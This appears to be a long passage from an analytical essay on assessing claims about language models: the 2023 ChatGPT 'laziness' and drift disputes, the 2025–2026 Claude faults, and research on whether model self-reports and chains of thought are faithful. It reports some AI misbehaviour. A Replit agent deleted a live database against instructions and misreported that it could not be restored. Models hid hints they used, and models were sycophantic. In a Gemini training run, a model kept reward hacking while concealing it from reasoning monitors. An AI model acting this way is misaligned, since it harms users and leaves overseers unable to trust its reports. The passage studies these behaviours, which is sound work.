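It is much easier to discover that a rule works than to notice that it has stopped working. In 2022 the step-by-step phrase raised accuracy on MultiArith problems from about 18% to about 79%, so anyone who tried it on a few problems would probably have seen the difference. When later models no longer needed the phrase, prompts that included it still got right answers, so there was no visible change. Someone who always includes the phrase never sees the answers without it, and can go on crediting it for what the model would have done anyway.

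The harm from an outdated instruction is also hard to see. A customer who receives the correct refund does not know that the chatbot looked up the order twice. The cost of the extra lookup is mixed with every other cost on the bill, and the person who pays the bill may never have seen the prompt. When the instruction does cause an error, people are more likely to suspect the model than a sentence that has been in the prompt for two years.

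Copies of the rule "think step by step" continue to circulate. Once a course or template includes it, students and users can pass it on without knowing which model it was for. The same happens when developers copy a project along with its instruction file. A company that revises its own guide can't change the copies other people have made.

Even an up-to-date guide can mislead a hurried reader. Anthropic's prompting guide covers 16 models on one page and names the model when advice applies to only one, but readers who copy the advice may leave out the name.

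Old instructions stay in prompts partly because developers are usually expected to add instructions but rarely to delete them. A developer adds a line to fix a failure that a customer has just reported. Deleting it later brings no visible reward, and the developer may get the blame if something then goes wrong. If nobody recorded why the line was there, leaving it alone seems safer.

Anthropic's coding agent now has a command that looks for outdated instructions, and OpenAI's can adapt a project's prompts to a new model. Martin recommends the Anthropic command to developers who have just switched models. It checks the prompts and instruction files in the developer's working folder, but someone still has to run it, and it cannot check copies in other people's courses and templates.

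## The "winter break" theory and complaints that a model has got worse

In late 2023, many users thought ChatGPT had become lazy, and some blamed the time of year. Within days, a developer ran a test that seemed to confirm the seasonal explanation. People often complain that a model has got worse. They are usually claiming both that its answers have changed and that they know why, and each claim needs its own evidence.

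### How ChatGPT got a winter break

After OpenAI's developer event on 6 November 2023, users began to complain that GPT-4 was writing shorter and less detailed code, according to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*. Science Times (2023) mentions a user who asked ChatGPT for help the day after Thanksgiving and got a reply saying to fill in the remaining data themselves. Ethan Mollick of Wharton tried the model informally and thought the complaints might be justified. CIO Dive reports his impression that it could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work.

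On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints and wrote, "We haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional." It added that a model's behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

If the model was the same as in November, users had to find something else that had changed, and the date was an obvious candidate. One person replied to OpenAI by wondering whether language models "get seasonal depression", since a model that imitates people and has been given the date might be less useful in winter. Another user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that ChatGPT had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and leave bigger projects for the new year. ChatGPT could have been given the date, because a product can include it in the text it adds to a prompt.

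Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this on 11 December. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced his post. Lynch repeatedly sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request, to write a machine-learning program without using existing libraries. The standing instructions gave the month as May in half of the requests and December in the other half. The 477 May answers averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 December answers averaged 4,086. The p-value was below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, which means that if the date made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about once in four million experiments.

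The next day Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, posted that he still could not reproduce the result "at N=240" and that ChatGPT had no seasonal affective disorder.

### Checking the figures

Lynch's figures imply that the lengths of the answers had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. A p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ means that the gap of 212 characters was about 5.2 times its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The standard error was therefore about 41 characters. For two groups of 477, it equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/477), or about 0.065, and 41 divided by 0.065 is about 630.

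The gap between the months was about a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer just 59% of the time. A user could hardly notice such a difference in daily work, and it is far too small to explain why people were getting programs with pieces missing.

A small experiment could easily miss it too. Arawjo's word "still" implies an earlier attempt, probably the one Ximalaya Technology Team describes without naming the user. That attempt had 80 answers for each month and a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The table shows how often an experiment would miss a real effect, meaning that its p-value would be above 0.05. The middle column assumes the true gap was the 212 characters Lynch measured. The last column assumes 132 characters, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval around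 his result.

| Answers for each month | Chance of missing a gap of 212 characters | Chance of missing a gap of 132 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 43% | 74% |
| 120 | 26% | 63% |
| 240 | 4% | 37% |

The test with 80 answers therefore had close to an even chance of missing the effect, so its result is weak evidence. Its p-value would be consistent with a gap of about 170 characters, if the answers varied as much as Lynch's did and the December ones were shorter.

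Arawjo's larger test is more informative. If "N=240" meant 240 answers for each month, the test had only about a 1 in 25 chance of missing an effect as big as Lynch's. If it meant 240 in total, the chance was about 1 in 4. Lynch used "N" for the size of each group, so Arawjo probably did too. The result is good evidence against a gap of 212 characters, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

Arawjo also thought Lynch's test was flawed because the lengths of the answers did not follow a bell curve, which he believed ruled out a t-test, the standard method for comparing two averages. This objection is weaker than the failed replication. The average length of hundreds of answers closely follows a bell curve even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are extremely long. Irregular lengths are therefore unlikely to have given an ordinary chance difference a p-value of two in ten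 million.

Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the gap was small and "could well just be due to chance". Lynch's p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the result on his own prompt, but something other than the date could still have caused the gap. For example, if he collected all the May answers before the December ones, a change in OpenAI's service between the two batches would have looked like an effect of the date.

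### One prompt and two months

Lynch's 954 answers were all to the same request, so they are little evidence about other requests. The date could have worked like "please" in the Wharton experiment, which had a large effect on some prompts, the opposite effect on others and almost none on average.

Lynch may have used a single prompt partly because of cost, since Ximalaya Technology Team estimates that the test cost about $28. But for the same money, Lynch could have used 95 prompts and collected five answers to each one for each month, which would have tested the theory much better.

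Comparing two months is also a weak test of why the date matters. If each month's name changed the length of answers at random, December's would still be shorter than May's half the time. The winter break theory predicts more specifically that answers should be short in late December and recover in January, and probably that they should also get shorter at weekends and in August. Zaharia suggested that text written in December may contain less detail than text written in May, which would explain Lynch's result equally well. A model could reproduce this difference without having learned anything about holidays.

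The theory also fits the timing of the complaints badly. They began in November, when a model that behaved like an office worker should not yet have slowed down.

### Short answers and missing code

Lynch measured length, but news reports treated it as a measure of effort. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* reported that GPT-4 Turbo was about 5% "less productive" when it believed it was the holiday season. A program can be 5% shorter because it has fewer comments or shorter variable names, and a long response can be useless if it explains what the user should write instead of writing it.

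A better measure would count how often the model left out work it had been asked to do. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* did this for the coding tool Aider. The tool's developer collected 89 tasks that involved moving a piece of code within a large file. GPT-4 Turbo tended to skip the code and leave a comment such as "include original method body" in its place. An automatic check compared the amount of code before and after the move, so that a comment would not count as the moved code.

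With Aider's usual instructions, the model completed 20% of the tasks and left lazy comments in 12. When Aider asked for the changes as a "unified diff", a standard format that programs use to update files, the model completed 61% and left lazy comments in only four. Aider's explanation is that the format makes the model write as if for a program, which can't fill in gaps as a person can. The experiment shows that a change of format could remove much of the laziness in the middle of winter, though it doesn't prove Aider's explanation.

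The remedies that users recommended to each other did worse. Someone replied to OpenAI's post that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" fixed the problem, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* stated that the chatbot "definitely works better" if users say they have no hands. Aider tried a prompt in which the user claimed to be blind, to have no hands and to be traumatised by incomplete code, and promised a $2,000 tip, but this lowered the score with both formats.

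Aider also ran the GPT-4 model from June 2023, which completed 26% of the tasks with the usual instructions, even though more than a quarter of the files were too big for it to process. GPT-4 Turbo completed 20%, a difference of only about five tasks, so this is weak evidence. But it fits a simple explanation for the complaints, that the new model OpenAI introduced in November left out more code than the old one.

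OpenAI never endorsed the seasonal theory. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 25 January 2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that the company said would complete tasks more thoroughly. The update was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", but OpenAI did not say what had caused them. If winter had been the cause, the problem would have gone away without an update. A post on the forum of the code editor Cursor soon reported that the new model had done worse than the old one on Aider's test.

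On 4 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy". Nagpaul (2024) reported this for Fortune in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* and repeated Lynch's result without mentioning that Arawjo had failed to reproduce it almost two months earlier. Nagpaul also wrote that Altman had compared training chat models to training puppies, which don't always respond the same way.

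### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Nagpaul's article also cited an older study in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from about 97% to under 3% in three months. The researchers had already replaced those figures by the time the article appeared.

*ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* lists some of the causes that users suggested in the first half of 2023 for ChatGPT's apparent decline, such as a surge in new customers or a decision by OpenAI to save on processing. In response to months of such rumours, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. In the first edition of the paper, they gave both versions 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime.

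The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out the problem in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, and ran the same test on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes, and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, but neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in the answer they usually gave.

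Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers and several new tasks. The table gives some of the revised paper's results for GPT-4.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | The June version gave an answer without any working |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% | The same |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | The June version put formatting marks around the code |
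| Write correct code, ignoring text around it | 52% | 70% | The code itself had improved |
| Answer questions from opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% | The June version usually declined to give an opinion |
| Answer medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% | Some old errors disappeared and new ones appeared |

The revised results on primes partly support each side. The June version was guessing, since it called almost everything composite. But if the March version still recognised about 97% of the primes, it must have got about 71% of the composites right to score 84% overall, so it was doing more than guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor had used only difficult composites, with no factor below 30. More than half of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even, and the March version could reject an even number in one line.

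The results on happy numbers are harder for the critics to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1, so 13 is happy. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed that the March version only partly carried out its reasoning about primes, because it listed the possible factors of 19,997 without dividing by any of them. With happy numbers, its written reasoning clearly helped, as its accuracy was 27.0% when asked only for an answer and 83.6% when asked to think step by step. The same request raised the June version's accuracy by only about three percentage points, because that version did not follow it and gave replies averaging ten characters.

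Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still holds. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Companies adjust behaviour cheaply and often through further training, so it can change a great deal while capability stays the same. Chen and colleagues measured behaviour, because they gave both versions the same prompts. To show that the June version could no longer count happy numbers, they would have had to try many ways of getting it to write out its working and fail with all of them.

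Some of the changes were very small. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and the share of answers that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5% in the June version, which still used the brackets but capitalized the answer. The capital letter would hardly matter to a reader, but a program that looks for "[yes]" would stop working. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that users whose prompts have stopped working get little comfort from hearing that the model still has the capability.

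Neither side found evidence for the rumour that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI denied the rumour, but many users saw the denial as gaslighting and then took the study as proof that the rumour was true. Zaharia, who co-wrote the study, confirmed that it did not suggest OpenAI had done this.

### Comparing a model with itself

Because a model's answers vary by chance, a comparison over time needs a measure of this ordinary variation. Chen and colleagues put the opinion-poll questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between March and June, 27% changed, which is well beyond chance.

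Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a comparison a null test and argues that every claim of drift should come with one. Kaplan also wants studies that find no change to state how large a change they could have missed, as the table of replications above does for Lynch's effect.

Users who say that a model has got worse usually have nothing like this. They compare today's answers with their memory of earlier ones, and they may remember the impressive ones best. Suppose a model gets 70% of tasks right and never changes. About 17% of new users will see it succeed at their first five tasks (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). It will then fail at an average of 1.5 of their next five, so it will seem to them to have got worse. This is regression to the mean again. People also give a model harder tasks once they trust it, and they find more of its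 limits the longer they use it. Those who doubted the complaints in 2023 favoured this last explanation.

### The faults at Anthropic in 2025

These explanations can be wrong too. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude began to report poor or inconsistent answers, and at first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). It wasn't. Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that three separate faults had damaged Claude's answers between August and early September:

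- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts.
- A faulty setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips sometimes made it overlook the most likely next token.

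These faults were in the systems that run the models, which most users have no reason to think about. None of them changed the models' weights.

The routing error began on 5 August and affected few requests until 29 August, when it became more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the bad answers were concentrated among fewer people. One programmer could correctly report an afternoon of bad answers while a colleague correctly reported no problem.

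Anthropic first admitted the problem on its status page, before publishing the full explanation. Willison (2025) copied the dates from that page and noted that Anthropic was responding there to accusations of deliberate degradation. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the routing error began.

In its full explanation, which Willison quotes, Anthropic rejected the users' main theory outright, writing that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Customers could not check the company's claim about itself, but the faults it described, such as Thai characters appearing in English answers, don't look like a way of saving money.

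### Claude Code in 2026

A similar dispute began in spring 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic admitted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three changes to the product had made it worse.

| In force | Change | Intended benefit | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
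| 26 March to 10 April | Removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | Cheaper and faster restarts | A bug repeated the removal at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Less wordy answers | Scores fell by 3% on one of Anthropic's tests |

Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Claude Code had got worse but the models had not, and someone who uses Claude only through Claude Code can't tell which of the two has changed.

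InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the symptoms were confusing because they depended on when people used the product and which features they relied on. The forgetfulness bug affected only sessions that had been left idle, so a programmer who took a long lunch would have met it every afternoon and might reasonably have concluded that Claude gets worse later in the day.

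Anthropic's checks missed all this at first, partly because many of its staff were not using the version of Claude Code that customers had. An unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning also hid the forgetfulness bug in most sessions. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when engineers ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. Like a replication with 80 answers, a company's failure to reproduce a complaint is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic credited the users who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

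By then many customers were angry. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had cancelled subscriptions and complained of being "gaslit", and that a senior executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that silence increases speculation, and adds that some users had assumed they were causing the problem themselves.

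The idea that companies secretly reduce quality to save money came up in every one of these disputes. In December 2023, the journalist Louise Matsakis observed in Semafor that a lazier ChatGPT would save OpenAI money, but that doesn't show that OpenAI made it lazy. By Anthropic's account, the theory was wrong about the faults of 2025. It was partly right about Claude Code. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort after its own tests showed "slightly lower intelligence" in return for much shorter waits, and it removed old reasoning to make sessions cheaper to resume. The company still wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "models" means the weights, but a customer who guessed that Anthropic was giving up some quality for speed would have been right. The change of effort was not a secret, though, because Anthropic announced it in a message in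 the product.

Claude Code also shows when length matters. A final answer can be short without being worse, but a model that writes less reasoning beforehand often does worse on hard problems, as GPT-4 did with happy numbers. Kaplan found that reasoning can also hide a change in the model. A small model was trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, they were visibly worse, and they worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. Someone who tests a model before and after an update therefore needs to keep the reasoning setting the same, and ideally to test with reasoning both on and off.

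Users of Claude Code could have made part of this comparison themselves by setting the effort back to high, which took a single command. If the answers had then improved, the new default would have been the likely cause. Anthropic added notices to make the setting easier to find, but most users left it on medium.

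## Asking a model to explain itself

Unlike a dog owner, a programmer who wonders why Claude Code has become forgetful can ask it. A self-report is a model's statement about its own reasons, abilities or past outputs. Many users trust self-reports because they assume that a model knows why it acted, what it can do and what it wrote, and will tell them if asked.

### The accused students and the deleted database

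In May 2023 Jared Mumm, an instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce, suspected students in an animal science course of using ChatGPT. Inside Higher Ed reported that he pasted their writing into ChatGPT and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT answered yes, according to NBC DFW's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*. Mumm then emailed the class that everyone would get an "incomplete" and that anyone he found guilty would get a zero.

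Some press reports made the outcome sound worse than it was. Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students After ChatGPT Falsely Claims It Wrote Their Papers* (2023) stated in its headline that the whole class had failed, and relayed a claim by one student's partner that some seniors were temporarily denied their diplomas. Texas A&M University-Commerce replied that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation because of the dispute. Some students had a temporary "incomplete" while Mumm worked out with them whether they had used AI. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reports that Mumm later reversed his position.

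ChatGPT had no record of whether it had written the essays, because nothing from a student's conversation would have appeared in Mumm's conversation. A Reddit user pasted in a passage from Mumm's doctoral dissertation and got the reply that this too could have come from a model like ChatGPT.

A model might still recognise its own style. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic cites earlier studies in which models had some ability to do so. But the model would be guessing from the text rather than remembering writing it, and even a fairly good guess can be unfair to students. If 20 of 100 essays came from a chatbot, and the model flags 75% of those and 25% of the others, it will accuse 15 guilty students and 20 innocent ones.

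In the second incident, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked".

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state. On 19 July he posted that the agent had been wrong and "the rollback did work", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He got the data back in both accounts, though Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered it manually.

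Lemkin could check that the database was gone and test the claim about rollbacks by trying one, but he had no such way to check whether the agent had panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating live databases from development ones, improving rollbacks and building a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures make sense whether or not the agent was right about its motive.

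### How a model produces a self-report

When a user asks an agent "Why did you delete the database?", the model writes its answer one token at a time, as it does with any other text. The conversation may include the commands the agent ran and their results, but the model can answer without finding out what caused the deletion. Its training text contains many stories about people who broke something at work, some of whom panicked, so "I panicked" is a likely reply to an angry question after a disaster, even if nothing like panic happened inside the model. A different model given the same conversation could write an equally convincing confession, even though it had deleted nothing.

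But a model may sometimes have access to the cause. As it processes a conversation, it computes activations, which are the numbers that represent its internal state at each token, and it can use activations from earlier tokens when it writes later ones. Some information about how it chose an earlier word may therefore be available when a user asks about that word. Researchers can test whether the model uses this information in its explanation.

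Lindsey gives four requirements for a self-report to count as introspection. Two of them are that the report must be accurate and that it must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may say this only because its developers trained it to.

The third requirement is that the model does not infer the answer from its own earlier output. A model that keeps returning to one subject may correctly say that it is obsessed with it, but anyone reading the conversation could say the same. Finally, the report must depend on some internal recognition of the state. If researchers stimulate a model to make it more likely to say "love", it may complete the phrase "I am thinking about" with that word without recognising anything about itself.

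### People also explain choices they can't observe

Psychologists had found a similar problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

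Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their own behaviour with shared ideas about what causes such behaviour. As evidence, they pointed out that observers who had not taken part in an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had. They thought people tend to be right about themselves when the real cause is obvious, but that an observer would then be right too.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this standard was unfair. The effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers' choices, and each shopper knew only their own. A language model has a similar limitation. Researchers can run it with and without a sentence in the prompt and see that the sentence changed the answer. The model processes each prompt separately, so it never has both answers to compare.

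The observers suggest that a useful test is whether a model explains or predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information. If it doesn't, its self-report may still be worth reading, but only as the opinion of a well-informed observer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For one simple task, researchers could compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second network that approximates its calculations. This network is built from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers traced which features contributed to an answer, then tested their conclusions by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

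Claude added 36 and 59 using two sets of features in parallel. One set estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other found the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. They also checked that Claude used the same kinds of features in this conversation as when they gave it the sum alone.

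The researchers think Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Nothing in that process required its method to match the explanations.

Other models don't seem to use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. The researchers propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm.

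The comparison shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong about the process, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. A user who follows Claude's explanation will still reach 95 and can be more confident in the answer, because the method it describes is valid even though Claude didn't use it.

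### Do models mention the hints they use?

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use it to reach the answer, which it can't do with an explanation given afterwards. The chain of thought may still not be an accurate record of how the model decided, though it is easy to read it as one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives examples of Claude describing its own reasoning correctly and incorrectly. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step in its written reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. When a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, looking for steps that would lead to it. The researchers' tools capture only part of what a model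 does, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

In 2025 Anthropic also ran a larger test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that did not require looking inside the model. Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

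Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of room. The researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting hints earned reward. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size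 did.

These percentages depend a good deal on how researchers count. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, two of the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance. A difference of ten points between two studies may therefore come from different counting methods.

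A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but the answers may omit it just because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

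The kind of hint can make an even bigger difference. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logical puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If this holds for other models, users will often read about the hints a model rejects but seldom about those it follows.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without built-in reasoning. This held for different types of cue and after the researchers allowed for false positives.

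A chain of thought can be incomplete and still affect the answer. Young cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely by task. A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question without written reasoning, but if it needs the reasoning to solve a problem, the reasoning is at least part of the explanation. Baker and colleagues argue that chains of thought can therefore remain useful for catching misbehaviour even if they leave things out.

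### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers could try to correct a model by penalising any reasoning in which it plans to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests but solves nothing else.

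Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small run that was not part of any model the company released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

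If the signs of hacking are a good guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were about 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to about 80. The vocabulary of hacking declined much faster, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. Someone who judged the run by the vocabulary alone would have thought it was going well.

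Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although it comes from small runs. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

In operant conditioning terms, Google's penalty punished the model for mentioning shortcuts, not for taking them. Similarly, many dog trainers warn owners against punishing a growl, because the dog may stop growling and still bite.

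### Evidence that models can report some internal states

Some self-reports pass tests that an imitation of human explanations would fail. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one language model to predict its own behaviour in simple hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it was drawing on information that the records did not contain. This advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

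Models can also tell, to some extent, what they know. Kadavath and colleagues, cited by Young, showed that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Anthropic's researchers found part of a mechanism for this in Claude. By default, certain features lead it to say that it doesn't have enough information. Other features switch this response off when a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan.

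So when Claude says it doesn't know who Michael Batkin is, its answer depends on an internal state related to what it knows. But the mechanism can fail. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the default response may still switch off, and Claude may then invent an answer. The researchers caused this failure by activating the features for a familiar name, and Claude said that Michael Batkin played chess.

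Lindsey's experiments tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. In one, Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on a comparison text to get a pattern that represented capitals. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

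*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the wording of one such test. The prompt tells the model that a researcher will inject a thought about a particular word in half the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. A model could answer the first question correctly half the time by always saying yes, but guessing the word would be much harder.

When Lindsey injected a concept into the part of the network and at the strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. Claude detected the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own words. Lindsey ran several other experiments, and the table gives examples with Opus 4.1.

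| What Lindsey did | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Injected a concept while Claude was reading an unrelated sentence | Copied out the sentence correctly and named the concept separately |
| Inserted the word "bread" into Claude's last reply, where it didn't belong, and asked about it | Said that the word was an accident |
| Inserted "bread" and also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before it | Accepted the word as intentional |
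| Asked Claude to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them | Represented aquariums internally in both cases, but less strongly when told not to |

In the experiments with "bread", Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations, so it did more than reread the conversation and judge whether the word fitted. But Lindsey had supplied both the word and the activations, and Claude claimed to have intended a word it had not chosen.

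Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail. The test is unlike anything models meet in ordinary use, and much of what they add to a correct report may be invented. Claude described one injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment could not confirm that. Training also affects what models report. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better. A model that reports nothing may therefore have an ability that its training discourages it from using.

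These experiments give some support to a model's statement that it doesn't recognise a name, expects to get a question wrong or didn't mean to write a certain word. They give much less support to its explanation of why it took a complicated action. To test whether Replit's agent had panicked, researchers would need to identify an internal state that works like panic, find it in the agent before the deletion, and show that changing it changes what the agent does and reports. ChatGPT's claim about the Texas essays wasn't introspection, because the model hadn't written them earlier in the conversation and so had no act of writing to examine.

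### When a model agrees with its user's theory

When an owner who believes in canine guilt scolds a dog and gets a guilty look, the dog can seem to confirm the belief. But the owner has to interpret the look, because the dog can't explain it in words. A language model can state its user's theory in the user's own words and give reasons for it, then do the same for another user who believes the opposite.

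Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what its user seems to want to hear. Young describes two of the main studies. Sharma and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants consistently shifted their answers towards ones that users had suggested, and Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic. Both studies are several years old, so their results may not apply to current models.

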